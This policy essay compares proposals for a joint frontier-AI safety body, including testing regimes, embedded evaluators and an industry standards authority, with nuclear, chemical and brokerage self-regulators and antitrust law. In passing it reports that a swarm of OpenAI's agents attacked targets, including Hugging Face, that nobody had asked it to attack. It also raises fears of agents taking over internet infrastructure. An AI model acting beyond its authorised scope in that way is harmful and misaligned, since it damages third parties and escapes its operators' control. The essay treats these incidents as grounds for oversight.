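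That is level 5, but the government could use the power only for those four risks, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. In its accompanying legislative proposal, Anthropic tries to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company hires the most lenient tester. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Developers would then be unable to choose their own auditor, which the White House accord allows its signatories to do.

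A developer couldn't leave such a regime without giving up the American market. Amodei's support for it therefore shows that he would accept a law that also bound his competitors, but not necessarily that he would take the harder step of joining a private body that some of them could ignore.

Amodei's position moved further in September, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement) and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with wider coordination between governments to follow.

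By November Amodei wanted to put much of this into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such limits would restrict a company's internal work months before it has a product to release. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

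### Altman: certification through an international forum

Altman made his proposal in the *Financial Times* in July. According to Axios, he wants a US-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Anyone who failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. Certification alone would be level 3, but the power to take away that access would put the body at level 6.

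Only members get access to advanced models, and a government that wants them for its hospitals or its army might accept a good deal of inspection in return. This incentive is weaker for the companies that build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a forum's permission to use their own systems, so only the loss of foreign customers would threaten them.

For the United States, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asks the government to build on existing arrangements, including CAISI's pre-release testing and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. In return, OpenAI wants preemption, under which federal law displaces state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's framework specifies preemption far more fully than risk thresholds, methods of measurement or who would assess the models. Replacing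 several state laws with one federal regime might reduce a company's overall burden, even if the regime was binding.

Amodei disagrees with OpenAI on this point. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to Zvi's December 2026 commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. So two companies that both support federal regulation could still reject each other's bill.

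### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, which a company can adopt without waiting for a new institution. An outside organisation such as METR places a team inside a developer, with the same kind of ongoing access as employees. The team reports incidents, checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examines the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares the team to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

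An ordinary test comes at the end of development, after a company has spent its money and announced a launch. Outside evaluators who watch the training can notice a problem while it is still cheap to fix. They would also make a joint slowdown easier to verify, because they could report whether each company had really slowed down. But they can't stop anything themselves, so the arrangement is at level 4.

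Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By November Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. But Zvi argues that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient. If he is right, even the most willing companies limit what they accept at level 4, out of concern for trade secrets more than for the evaluators' power. A joint body would probably face the same limit, and a stricter one if its staff moved between competing companies.

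### What moved the companies towards a joint body

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could take a model off the market without any standing procedure, when export controls made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's order barred foreign nationals from using the models and cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, according to Axios, with no established rules to follow.

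To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to release its next model, GPT-5.6, at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. Hassabis called the action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" and said Washington needed something more reliable than improvised orders.

The review that Hassabis proposes could last 30 days, which is longer than the suspension lasted. A company might still prefer the review because it could plan a launch around it, whereas Anthropic lost products that customers had already started using. The suspension also made refusing to join a safety body less attractive. A body with published tests and a deadline looks less like a loss of freedom if the alternative is a government that may act overnight.

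Hassabis's body would make government action more predictable for developers only if the government promised to act through it. His essay proposes nothing that would prevent another emergency order. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports critics' worry that the body would leave Washington in control and merely make that control smoother to exercise.

Safety incidents added pressure over the summer. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing such a body before he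 published his essay, so the essay can't have started the talks.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to proceed without government oversight. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

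The fullest public description of its functions comes from 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article in Chinese that relays The Information's reporting. The authority would:

- support tests by third parties before a model's release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
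- accredit independent auditors

These functions would fill some of the gaps in the agreements companies have signed. For example, an auditor accredited by the authority would presumably have to use a common testing method, which the White House accord doesn't require. Clearer commitments would also make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it had kept a promise.

The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already tests models, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up with frontier models and want the authority to run tests too. How CAISI and the authority would divide the work is unsettled. The authority would be at level 3 if it only wrote standards and at level 4 if it also ran its own tests.

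The authority would define which models need assessment, but the plan also doesn't yet settle who may join or who must. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face assessment in the first round, though they could later if their models became capable enough. A private body probably could not assess a company that had not agreed to join, so Meta would have to consent or face customers, insurers or a government that insisted on the authority's approval.

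Stan reports that the enforcement powers have not been set out. Of the functions listed above, only accreditation comes with an obvious sanction, because the authority could withdraw it from a careless auditor. That would punish the auditor, but the developer could hire another. The reports of the plan date from September 2026, and it is unclear whether the authority had begun work by December.

The private plan was the companies' second choice. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a regulator that government and industry would run together. According to 李, the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan says it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true, since the executives' opposition may have influenced officials. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree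 on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

If 李's account is right, two companies that did not promote the planned body helped determine how much power it would have. Companies can stay out of a body, leave it or ignore its decisions, but they can also persuade a government not to create it. Membership lists would not show this influence, because the stronger body doesn't exist and so has no members to list.

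The table compares the proposals by the strongest power each would involve.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Level at first | Level later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | 4, voluntary | 5, as a condition of US deployment |
| Amodei's testing regime | The federal government, with third-party testers | 5, binding | Stricter if risks grow |
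| Embedded evaluators | Outside organisations working inside each company | 4, voluntary | 4, compulsory if governments legislate |
| Altman's forum | An international body under US leadership | 6, through access to models and markets | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The developers themselves | 3, probably voluntary | 4, if it runs its own tests |

### The case for refusing

The best argument for Zuckerberg's position is that each company should answer for its own products. A developer knows its model better than any committee does, and courts can hold the developer liable for harm. If a joint body approves a model that later causes a disaster, the developer can blame the approval and the body can blame the information it received, so nobody is clearly responsible. Common standards can also spread a mistake. If five companies design their safeguards to pass the same test,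 a danger the test misses may get past all five.

Amodei's partial answer is that compliance with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability, so the developer would remain responsible even after an approval. But liability works poorly for very large harms, because a company can't pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage if the claims exceed everything it owns, and a payment afterwards doesn't undo an epidemic. The point about shared blind spots is harder to answer. Hassabis's plan to update the tests frequently, perhaps every quarter, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

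Huang has a commercial interest in opposing such a body, because Nvidia sells the chips AI developers use and slower development could reduce its sales. There is also a serious argument for his position that doesn't depend on that interest. If a body writes rules too early, they may burden companies without reducing the risks that turn out to matter. Amodei made much the same argument about 2023 and 2024, when he favoured transparency over binding rules because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, which is the main point in dispute.

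Hassabis wants his tests to apply to models from every country, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit to them. The body could perhaps keep an untested model out of the US market, but it couldn't stop the developer from selling it elsewhere or recall an open model that people had already downloaded.

Smaller developers worry that the body will be a cartel of incumbents. The larger competitors of a company like Cohere, a Canadian developer, would define what counts as a frontier model, write the tests and choose the auditors. Compliance would also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. In a hypothetical example, a programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10 per cent from one that earns $200 million. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google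 and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing the approval process for generic drugs and making it so costly that no generic reaches the market. The criticism would apply more strongly to a private authority, since a federal agency at least answers to people other than the incumbents.

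Proponents reply that their rules exempt small companies. A post on X defending Anthropic, which The Code archived, says the company tries to design proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. It cites California's safety law, SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Hassabis would likewise exempt every model below the frontier. These exemptions largely answer the complaint for a company that is content to stay behind, but they do less for an ambitious one, which would lose its exemption just as it began to threaten the companies that wrote the rules.

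The objection that a joint body would act as a cartel is more about who controls the body than how much power it has. A board with an independent majority would make it easier for Cohere or Meta to join, because the incumbents couldn't use the rules against them. The same board would be riskier for the three founding companies, which would no longer control decisions about their own models. A body that recruits outsiders this way may therefore lose some of its original supporters.

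Competition law makes control even more important. An agreement among rivals to slow down their product development can look like an illegal restriction of supply, even if its purpose is safety. According to Lawfare, uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants would need government support. When the version with federal oversight stalled, the three companies may therefore have lost the legal protection for a slowdown, the most consequential power that Hassabis had suggested. A private authority might be unable to order a slowdown even if all its members wanted one.

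### Critics who want more authority

Other critics think such a body would be too weak. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also counts Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics of industry self-policing. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public concern without solving the underlying problem. That remark is somewhat credible because the Forum has been only an advisory body.

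Zvi objects that a rule requiring testing would change little, because the leading developers already test their models before release and let outsiders test them. The rule's effect would depend on whether a bad result has consequences. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to manipulate. So a body could reach level 4 and have almost no depth.

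Amodei largely agrees about the limits of voluntary action. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic, which he runs, is helping to plan a private authority while he campaigns for a public one. These positions are consistent if the private authority is a first step. Hassabis also presents voluntary review as a trial, after which the tests would become compulsory. But his plan relied on federal oversight for that step, and without it nobody outside the companies has the job of deciding when the trial ends.

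In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House would control. The suspension of Fable 5 makes political control a practical concern for developers. Some might accept a powerful inspector if they believed that a president couldn't use it to punish them. Amodei's demand for protection against political favouritism suggests that he shares this concern.

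### What governments would accept

Governments are more willing to bind companies than to bind themselves. The European Union already has a binding AI law and Australia plans one. But Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, but the call does not oblige any of them to accept an inspector. The United States and China have gone only as far as a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. Both are consultative, so neither government has to act on the other's warnings.

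### How much an endorsement costs

Hassabis's proposal won public support from Altman, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI within about a day. Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", which committed him to very little. After Amodei's September essay he wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei had asked for slower development, while Musk was describing slower deployment, which would let every company keep building.

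Misunderstandings of this kind are easy because nobody has published a charter. Each executive can support the version he imagines, in which his company keeps enough votes and the standards resemble its current practices. Executives also risk little by supporting a binding agency while the president opposes one. Amodei gets credit for proposing that the government should be able to block Anthropic's models, though it is unlikely to gain that power by law soon. He may well be sincere, and Anthropic's financial support for its legislative proposal would be some evidence of that, but his statements alone are not enough to tell.

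Conditional promises, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, have a similar defect. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Every developer could make this promise in good faith, but until a body exists that can organise a simultaneous pause, none would slow down because each would be waiting for the others.

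The objections are probably better evidence than the endorsements. Opposing a safety body brings bad publicity, so a company that does it probably means it. Embedded evaluators are also informative, because companies give up some time and confidentiality to host them. The promise of employee-like access was easy to make in September, and within three months Zvi reported that it had already shrunk.

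A draft charter would be a better test of what developers would accept than any of these statements. It would have to specify who chooses the board, how many votes are needed to delay a model, and what happens to a member that releases the model anyway. Each developer would then have to decide whether to let its competitors or a panel of outsiders overrule it, without knowing whose model would be reviewed first.

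## Industry bodies that police their own members

US nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers each have a private body, funded by its members, that sets rules for them. In all three industries, one firm's misconduct could hurt the others, but the bodies differ greatly in what happens to a member that ignores the rules.

| | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Responsible Care (chemicals) | FINRA (brokers) |
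|---|---|---|---|
| Why firms joined | Fear that one accident would ruin them all | Public distrust of the whole industry | Federal law requires it |
| Strongest power | Inspection (level 4) | Expulsion on paper (level 6), but only standards in practice (level 3) | Fines and expulsion (level 6) |
| Regulator behind it | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None with a role in the programme | Securities and Exchange Commission |
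| What happened | Plants ran far more reliably | Members improved no faster than other firms | Frequent penalties, though critics call them too light |

### Nuclear operators and their private inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, although no law required it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, says they did so because each utility was affected by what the others did. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for the same reason.

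The utilities were also in effect one another's insurers, as Devanney puts it in a blog post on INPO. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, all reactor owners contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

INPO monitors operating data from every plant and periodically sends teams to inspect it. The teams include experienced plant operators, who know where to look for problems. INPO then scores the plant, with 1 as the best score, but doesn't publish the result. Rees describes meetings at which the chief executives see one another's scores, so an executive whose plant scores badly has to face the people whose companies it endangers. Keeping the scores from the public probably makes plant staff more candid, since what they tell inspectors won't appear in the news.

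A utility would find it hard to leave INPO. Insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Devanney says a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance at all. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, even though the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Level 4 inspection has therefore not driven operators away.

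The plants also became much more reliable. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent in the three years before the article. These figures measure output, which relates only indirectly to safety, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO rather than from stricter federal rules and growing experience. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho describes, modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. By an INPO executive's estimate, a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so many of the safety improvements paid for themselves.

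Private pressure didn't always work. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO concluded in December 1985 that performance at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant, was still declining. The plant ran for another fifteen months, until the NRC ordered it to close on 31 March 1987 because of misconduct, including operators sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote a letter about the plant's "serious performance problems". Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC for Philadelphia Electric and maintained that it raised no new substantive issues. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of the largest fine in NRC history.

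INPO had found the problem first, but only the NRC, which Rees calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could close the plant. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes that the NRC issues operating licences, inspects plants and imposes civil penalties. INPO can also pass its findings on. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that INPO had done so twice, and that one of those disclosures led to a shutdown.

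Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to the chief executives' involvement and the harsh private reviews rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. Both explanations may be right, if embarrassment is enough to motivate most executives and the regulator deals with the rest. The NRC has regulated every US operator that has belonged to INPO, so nobody knows how well embarrassment would work alone.

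INPO's reliance on the NRC could soon matter more. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh justifies the plan partly by citing the industry's own safety culture. But if the NRC inspects less because INPO works well, a badly run utility will have less reason to listen to INPO.

INPO is also having trouble recruiting newcomers. When Camacho wrote in April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, many of them start-ups, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, says that newcomers question any expense that doesn't add directly to profit, and that they haven't seen INPO make a plant more reliable. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

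Several of these start-ups said they might join later, and many don't yet have a reactor to inspect. INPO also had confidentiality agreements with seven other companies, a step that often comes before membership talks. Still, Aalo's answer suggests that a company may want to know the government's rules before it accepts an industry body's. An AI developer could reason the same way about a standards authority while federal legislation is unsettled.

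### Chemical companies without inspectors

Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that most of the American public didn't distinguish individual chemical companies from the industry as a whole. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

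The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But companies set their own targets. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but set no minimum, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

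Each company assessed its own progress in a report that its chief executive signed and nobody from outside had to check. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently broke the rules, but it hadn't expelled anyone when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Expulsion might not have hurt a company much anyway. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade association codes, notes that firms can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without belonging to it.

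King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms; 130 of those firms took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous ones counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year and subtracted this from what it actually emitted. A positive result meant the plant was dirtier than comparable plants.

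Larger firms, firms more focused on chemicals and firms with better-known names were more likely to participate. So were firms with dirtier plants than others in the same line of business. The dirtier firms may have joined because they had the most to learn. They may also have wanted to be able to say, after an accident, that they had followed the industry's accepted practice. Membership that is supposed to identify careful companies can then attract careless ones, a problem economists call adverse selection.

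Members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models, they improved more slowly relative to similar plants. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the study is much better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. The models also explained only a small part of the variation in emissions, and members might have looked dirtier at the start because they reported emissions more carefully.

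The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After Responsible Care began, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to non-members. A consultative AI body could have the same effect if journalists and customers assumed its members were safe and examined only the other companies.

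In a 2003 study of four trade association programmes, including Responsible Care, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash found that heavier polluters tended to join where the association had no credible way to punish them, whereas a programme that did expel members attracted cleaner firms. This complicates the idea that giving a joint AI body more authority simply lowers participation. A credible penalty may keep out developers that never intended to comply, and may make membership more valuable to the others because customers can take it as a sign of compliance. But careless frontier developers are the ones the body most needs to reach, and keeping them out doesn't make them any safer.

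The chemical association later tightened its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes usually combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation. The association had to add such checks more than a decade after companies joined, by which time they were used to judging themselves.

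### Brokers who have to belong

A private body can expel members without a regulator's backing if membership is valuable enough. In 1817, New York's stockbrokers adopted a constitution for what became the New York Stock Exchange. If a member refused to follow its rules, the exchange could hear his case, then expel him and bar him from dealing with other members. Expulsion was a serious punishment because those members handled much of the business.

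*Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, describes how government later became involved. After the 1929 crash, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to oversee the exchanges. In 1938 it authorised private associations to police brokers who traded off the exchanges, because the SEC didn't have the means to do it itself. The law also let an association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts they gave each other, which gave brokers a strong reason to join. Congress didn't make membership compulsory for nearly all brokers until 1983.

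FINRA took over as the association that polices US securities brokers in 2007. It is now the only one, so a broker that disagrees with it can't move to a more lenient association. FINRA writes rules and enforces them with fines, orders and expulsion, but the SEC has to approve new rules and can change existing ones. A member that FINRA punishes can normally appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which reviews the case afresh, and finally to a federal court.

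Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, replaced an account fee of $100 a year with one of $5,000 a month. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found this fee and several other practices unreasonable. It ordered Alpine to stop charging such fees and compensate customers, and expelled it from FINRA. Alpine appealed, which suspended the expulsion but not the order to stop charging the fees. FINRA then accused Alpine of breaking that order more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 began a faster procedure to expel it, under which the expulsion would take effect before the SEC could review it.

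The appeals court blocked that part in November 2024. The majority held that a private organisation may exercise government power only if a public agency can approve, reject or change its decisions. The SEC could review an expulsion afterwards, but that might take months or years, and a brokerage that isn't allowed to trade could be bankrupt by then. Alpine could ask the SEC to suspend the expulsion during the review, but the SEC grants such requests only in exceptional circumstances.

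The ruling was a narrow, preliminary decision about fast-track expulsions. It left FINRA's other penalties alone because FINRA can return a fine or lift an order if the SEC disagrees. One judge, partly dissenting, would have restrained FINRA much further. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025, which left the structure intact but open to later challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). That day FINRA proposed giving firms extra time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025). FINRA has since changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion must wait for that review.

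In April 2026 a lower court dismissed Alpine's remaining claims. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts. Her main reason was that the SEC controls almost everything FINRA does. The eighth count, about the right to a jury trial, would have to go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for other brokers, who calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on the evidence FINRA collected.

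*Alpine* matters most for AI if a law makes a private body's approval compulsory, as Hassabis eventually wants. The problem in that case arose because federal law turned the loss of a private membership into a ban on doing business. The court's objection wouldn't apply to a voluntary AI body, because OpenAI could go on selling its models after being expelled. But if a law let that body keep OpenAI off the American market, a public agency would probably have to be able to overrule the decision before it took effect.

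A delay to one model is easier to undo than an expulsion, so the courts might let a delay take effect before it is reviewed. Much could also depend on the company's other sources of income, since the judges stressed that Alpine had no other significant business to keep it going. A complete ban on AI sales would leave Google with its advertising business but take away nearly all of Anthropic's revenue.

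FINRA's record on conduct is mixed. It had more than 1,000 investigations pending during the Alpine case, but critics consider it too gentle with large firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who says some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on investor lawsuits. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it labelled none, though SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG's clients may gain from criticism of brokers, but Bennett had no such obvious interest.

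A body can therefore have level 6 powers and still set penalties that its members treat as a normal expense. Public representatives outnumber industry ones on FINRA's board, which should help, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that public representatives may develop their own conflicts of interest. Brokers can't choose what FINRA inspects, but the same piece says that AI evaluators today see only the models that companies choose to show them, under confidentiality agreements negotiated for each release.

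### What competition law lets rivals do to each other

A private body without legal backing needs another way to penalize companies that break its rules. The obvious method is for other members to stop dealing with the offender. In the US, the Sherman Act of 1890 restricts this by forbidding companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

The Supreme Court applied the Act to a private enforcement system in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). To stop other manufacturers from copying their dress designs, the guild's members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild audited its members' books, held its own trials and fined members that broke its rules. The Court ruled the scheme illegal and did not accept the harm from copying as a justification. One of its objections was that the guild was acting as a private government, with its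 own rules and tribunals.

An AI body could get into similar trouble even with good intentions. Suppose its members agreed not to sell cloud computing to any developer that refused an inspection. They might sincerely believe the developer was dangerous, but they would also be cutting off a competitor.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) arose after the exchange told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two nonmember securities firms in Texas. The exchange gave the firms no explanation or hearing. Exchanges were supposed to regulate themselves under federal law, and the Court accepted that this role could protect some otherwise illegal actions. But this role didn't protect the exchange here, because its regulatory duties didn't require it to act without a fair procedure.

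Refusing to approve a product can also lead to a lawsuit. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that a trade association denied its gas burner a seal of approval after tests influenced by competitors, and that utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. A frontier developer whose model failed a test written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might bring a similar case, particularly if cloud providers or insurers then required a pass.

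In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buyers' cooperative doesn't automatically break antitrust law by expelling a member, unless it has market power or controls something firms need in order to compete. Expulsion from a voluntary AI body would therefore be harder to defend in court if developers needed membership to compete, but the threat of it would do little to deter them if membership were worth little.

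Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, took a fairly favourable view of self-regulation in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*. He argued that outdated interpretations of the law shouldn't block well-intended efforts and that clear, fair procedures help to prevent abuse. But he also said the authorities wouldn't accept rules "designed to exclude innovative rivals". Written tests, an independent appeal and a board without a majority of competitors would therefore make an AI body easier to defend.

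King and Lenox cite competition law as one reason the chemical industry association's board, made up of chemical executives, had so little control over how members followed the codes. FINRA has more freedom because Congress gave it its duties and the SEC supervises it.

AI companies have raised the antitrust problem but have not settled on what they want. Amodei called for government support but did not request a specific waiver. The planned Standards Authority probably doesn't need a waiver to publish test methods or accredit auditors, but a joint pause probably would. Congress could exempt a pause, and given FINRA's history, it would probably want a public agency to supervise the pause.

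### Whether the nuclear example fits AI

INPO is the most encouraging of the three bodies for AI, since it combined full membership with demanding inspections. But its founders barely competed with one another. Most were regional monopolies whose prices the state controlled. A utility could teach another to run a reactor more safely, or close a plant for repairs while its neighbour kept running, without losing customers. An AI developer that shares a training method or delays a launch may lose business within weeks.

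After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill held up the nuclear industry's INPO as an example. The commission's *Safety is not proprietary* called for the oil industry to fundamentally transform its safety culture and for more effective government oversight. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* called the idea of following INPO's example intriguing but listed two obstacles, competition law and the fear of exposing proprietary information. These obstacles hardly affect nuclear utilities, but AI developers face both of them.

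Competition may not prevent a body like INPO from keeping its members. Since the late 1990s many American reactors have sold electricity in competitive wholesale markets, and INPO has still kept every operator as a member. But an inspector at an AI developer might see the design of next year's model, while INPO's inspectors are unlikely to see a secret product because electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from.

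Competitors can still share the risk of an accident. The oil commission argued that an industry's reputation "ultimately turn[s] on its lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). Nuclear history supports this, even across borders. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close its reactors and hopes for an American nuclear revival faded. If one AI developer's model caused a catastrophe, governments might restrict every developer's models, including those of companies that had followed every rule. OpenAI experienced a milder version of this in June 2026, when it limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the government had acted against Anthropic.

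But shared risk doesn't guarantee compliance. After Bhopal, it got chemical companies to join Responsible Care but didn't make them improve any faster. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to free ride. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think without fixing the underlying problem. INPO's members had inspectors to prevent this, and a regulator that could close their plants.

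Shared risk is also a weaker motive for a company with little to lose. An established reactor owner could lose billions of dollars if the public turned against nuclear power, but a start-up with only a design could lose little beyond its investors' money. Similarly, an AI developer that is falling behind may accept a higher risk of an industry-wide disaster for a chance to catch up.

Congress could make the shared risk more concrete by requiring the five leading developers to pay equally for any catastrophe that one of them caused. A hypothetical accident with $50 billion in damage would then cost each of them $10 billion. Anthropic and xAI, for example, would each have a direct financial reason to want good inspectors at the other. Reactor owners have been under a similar arrangement for decades. The law would have to cover developers outside the body, or members could avoid paying by leaving.

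## The theory of when members join, stay or leave

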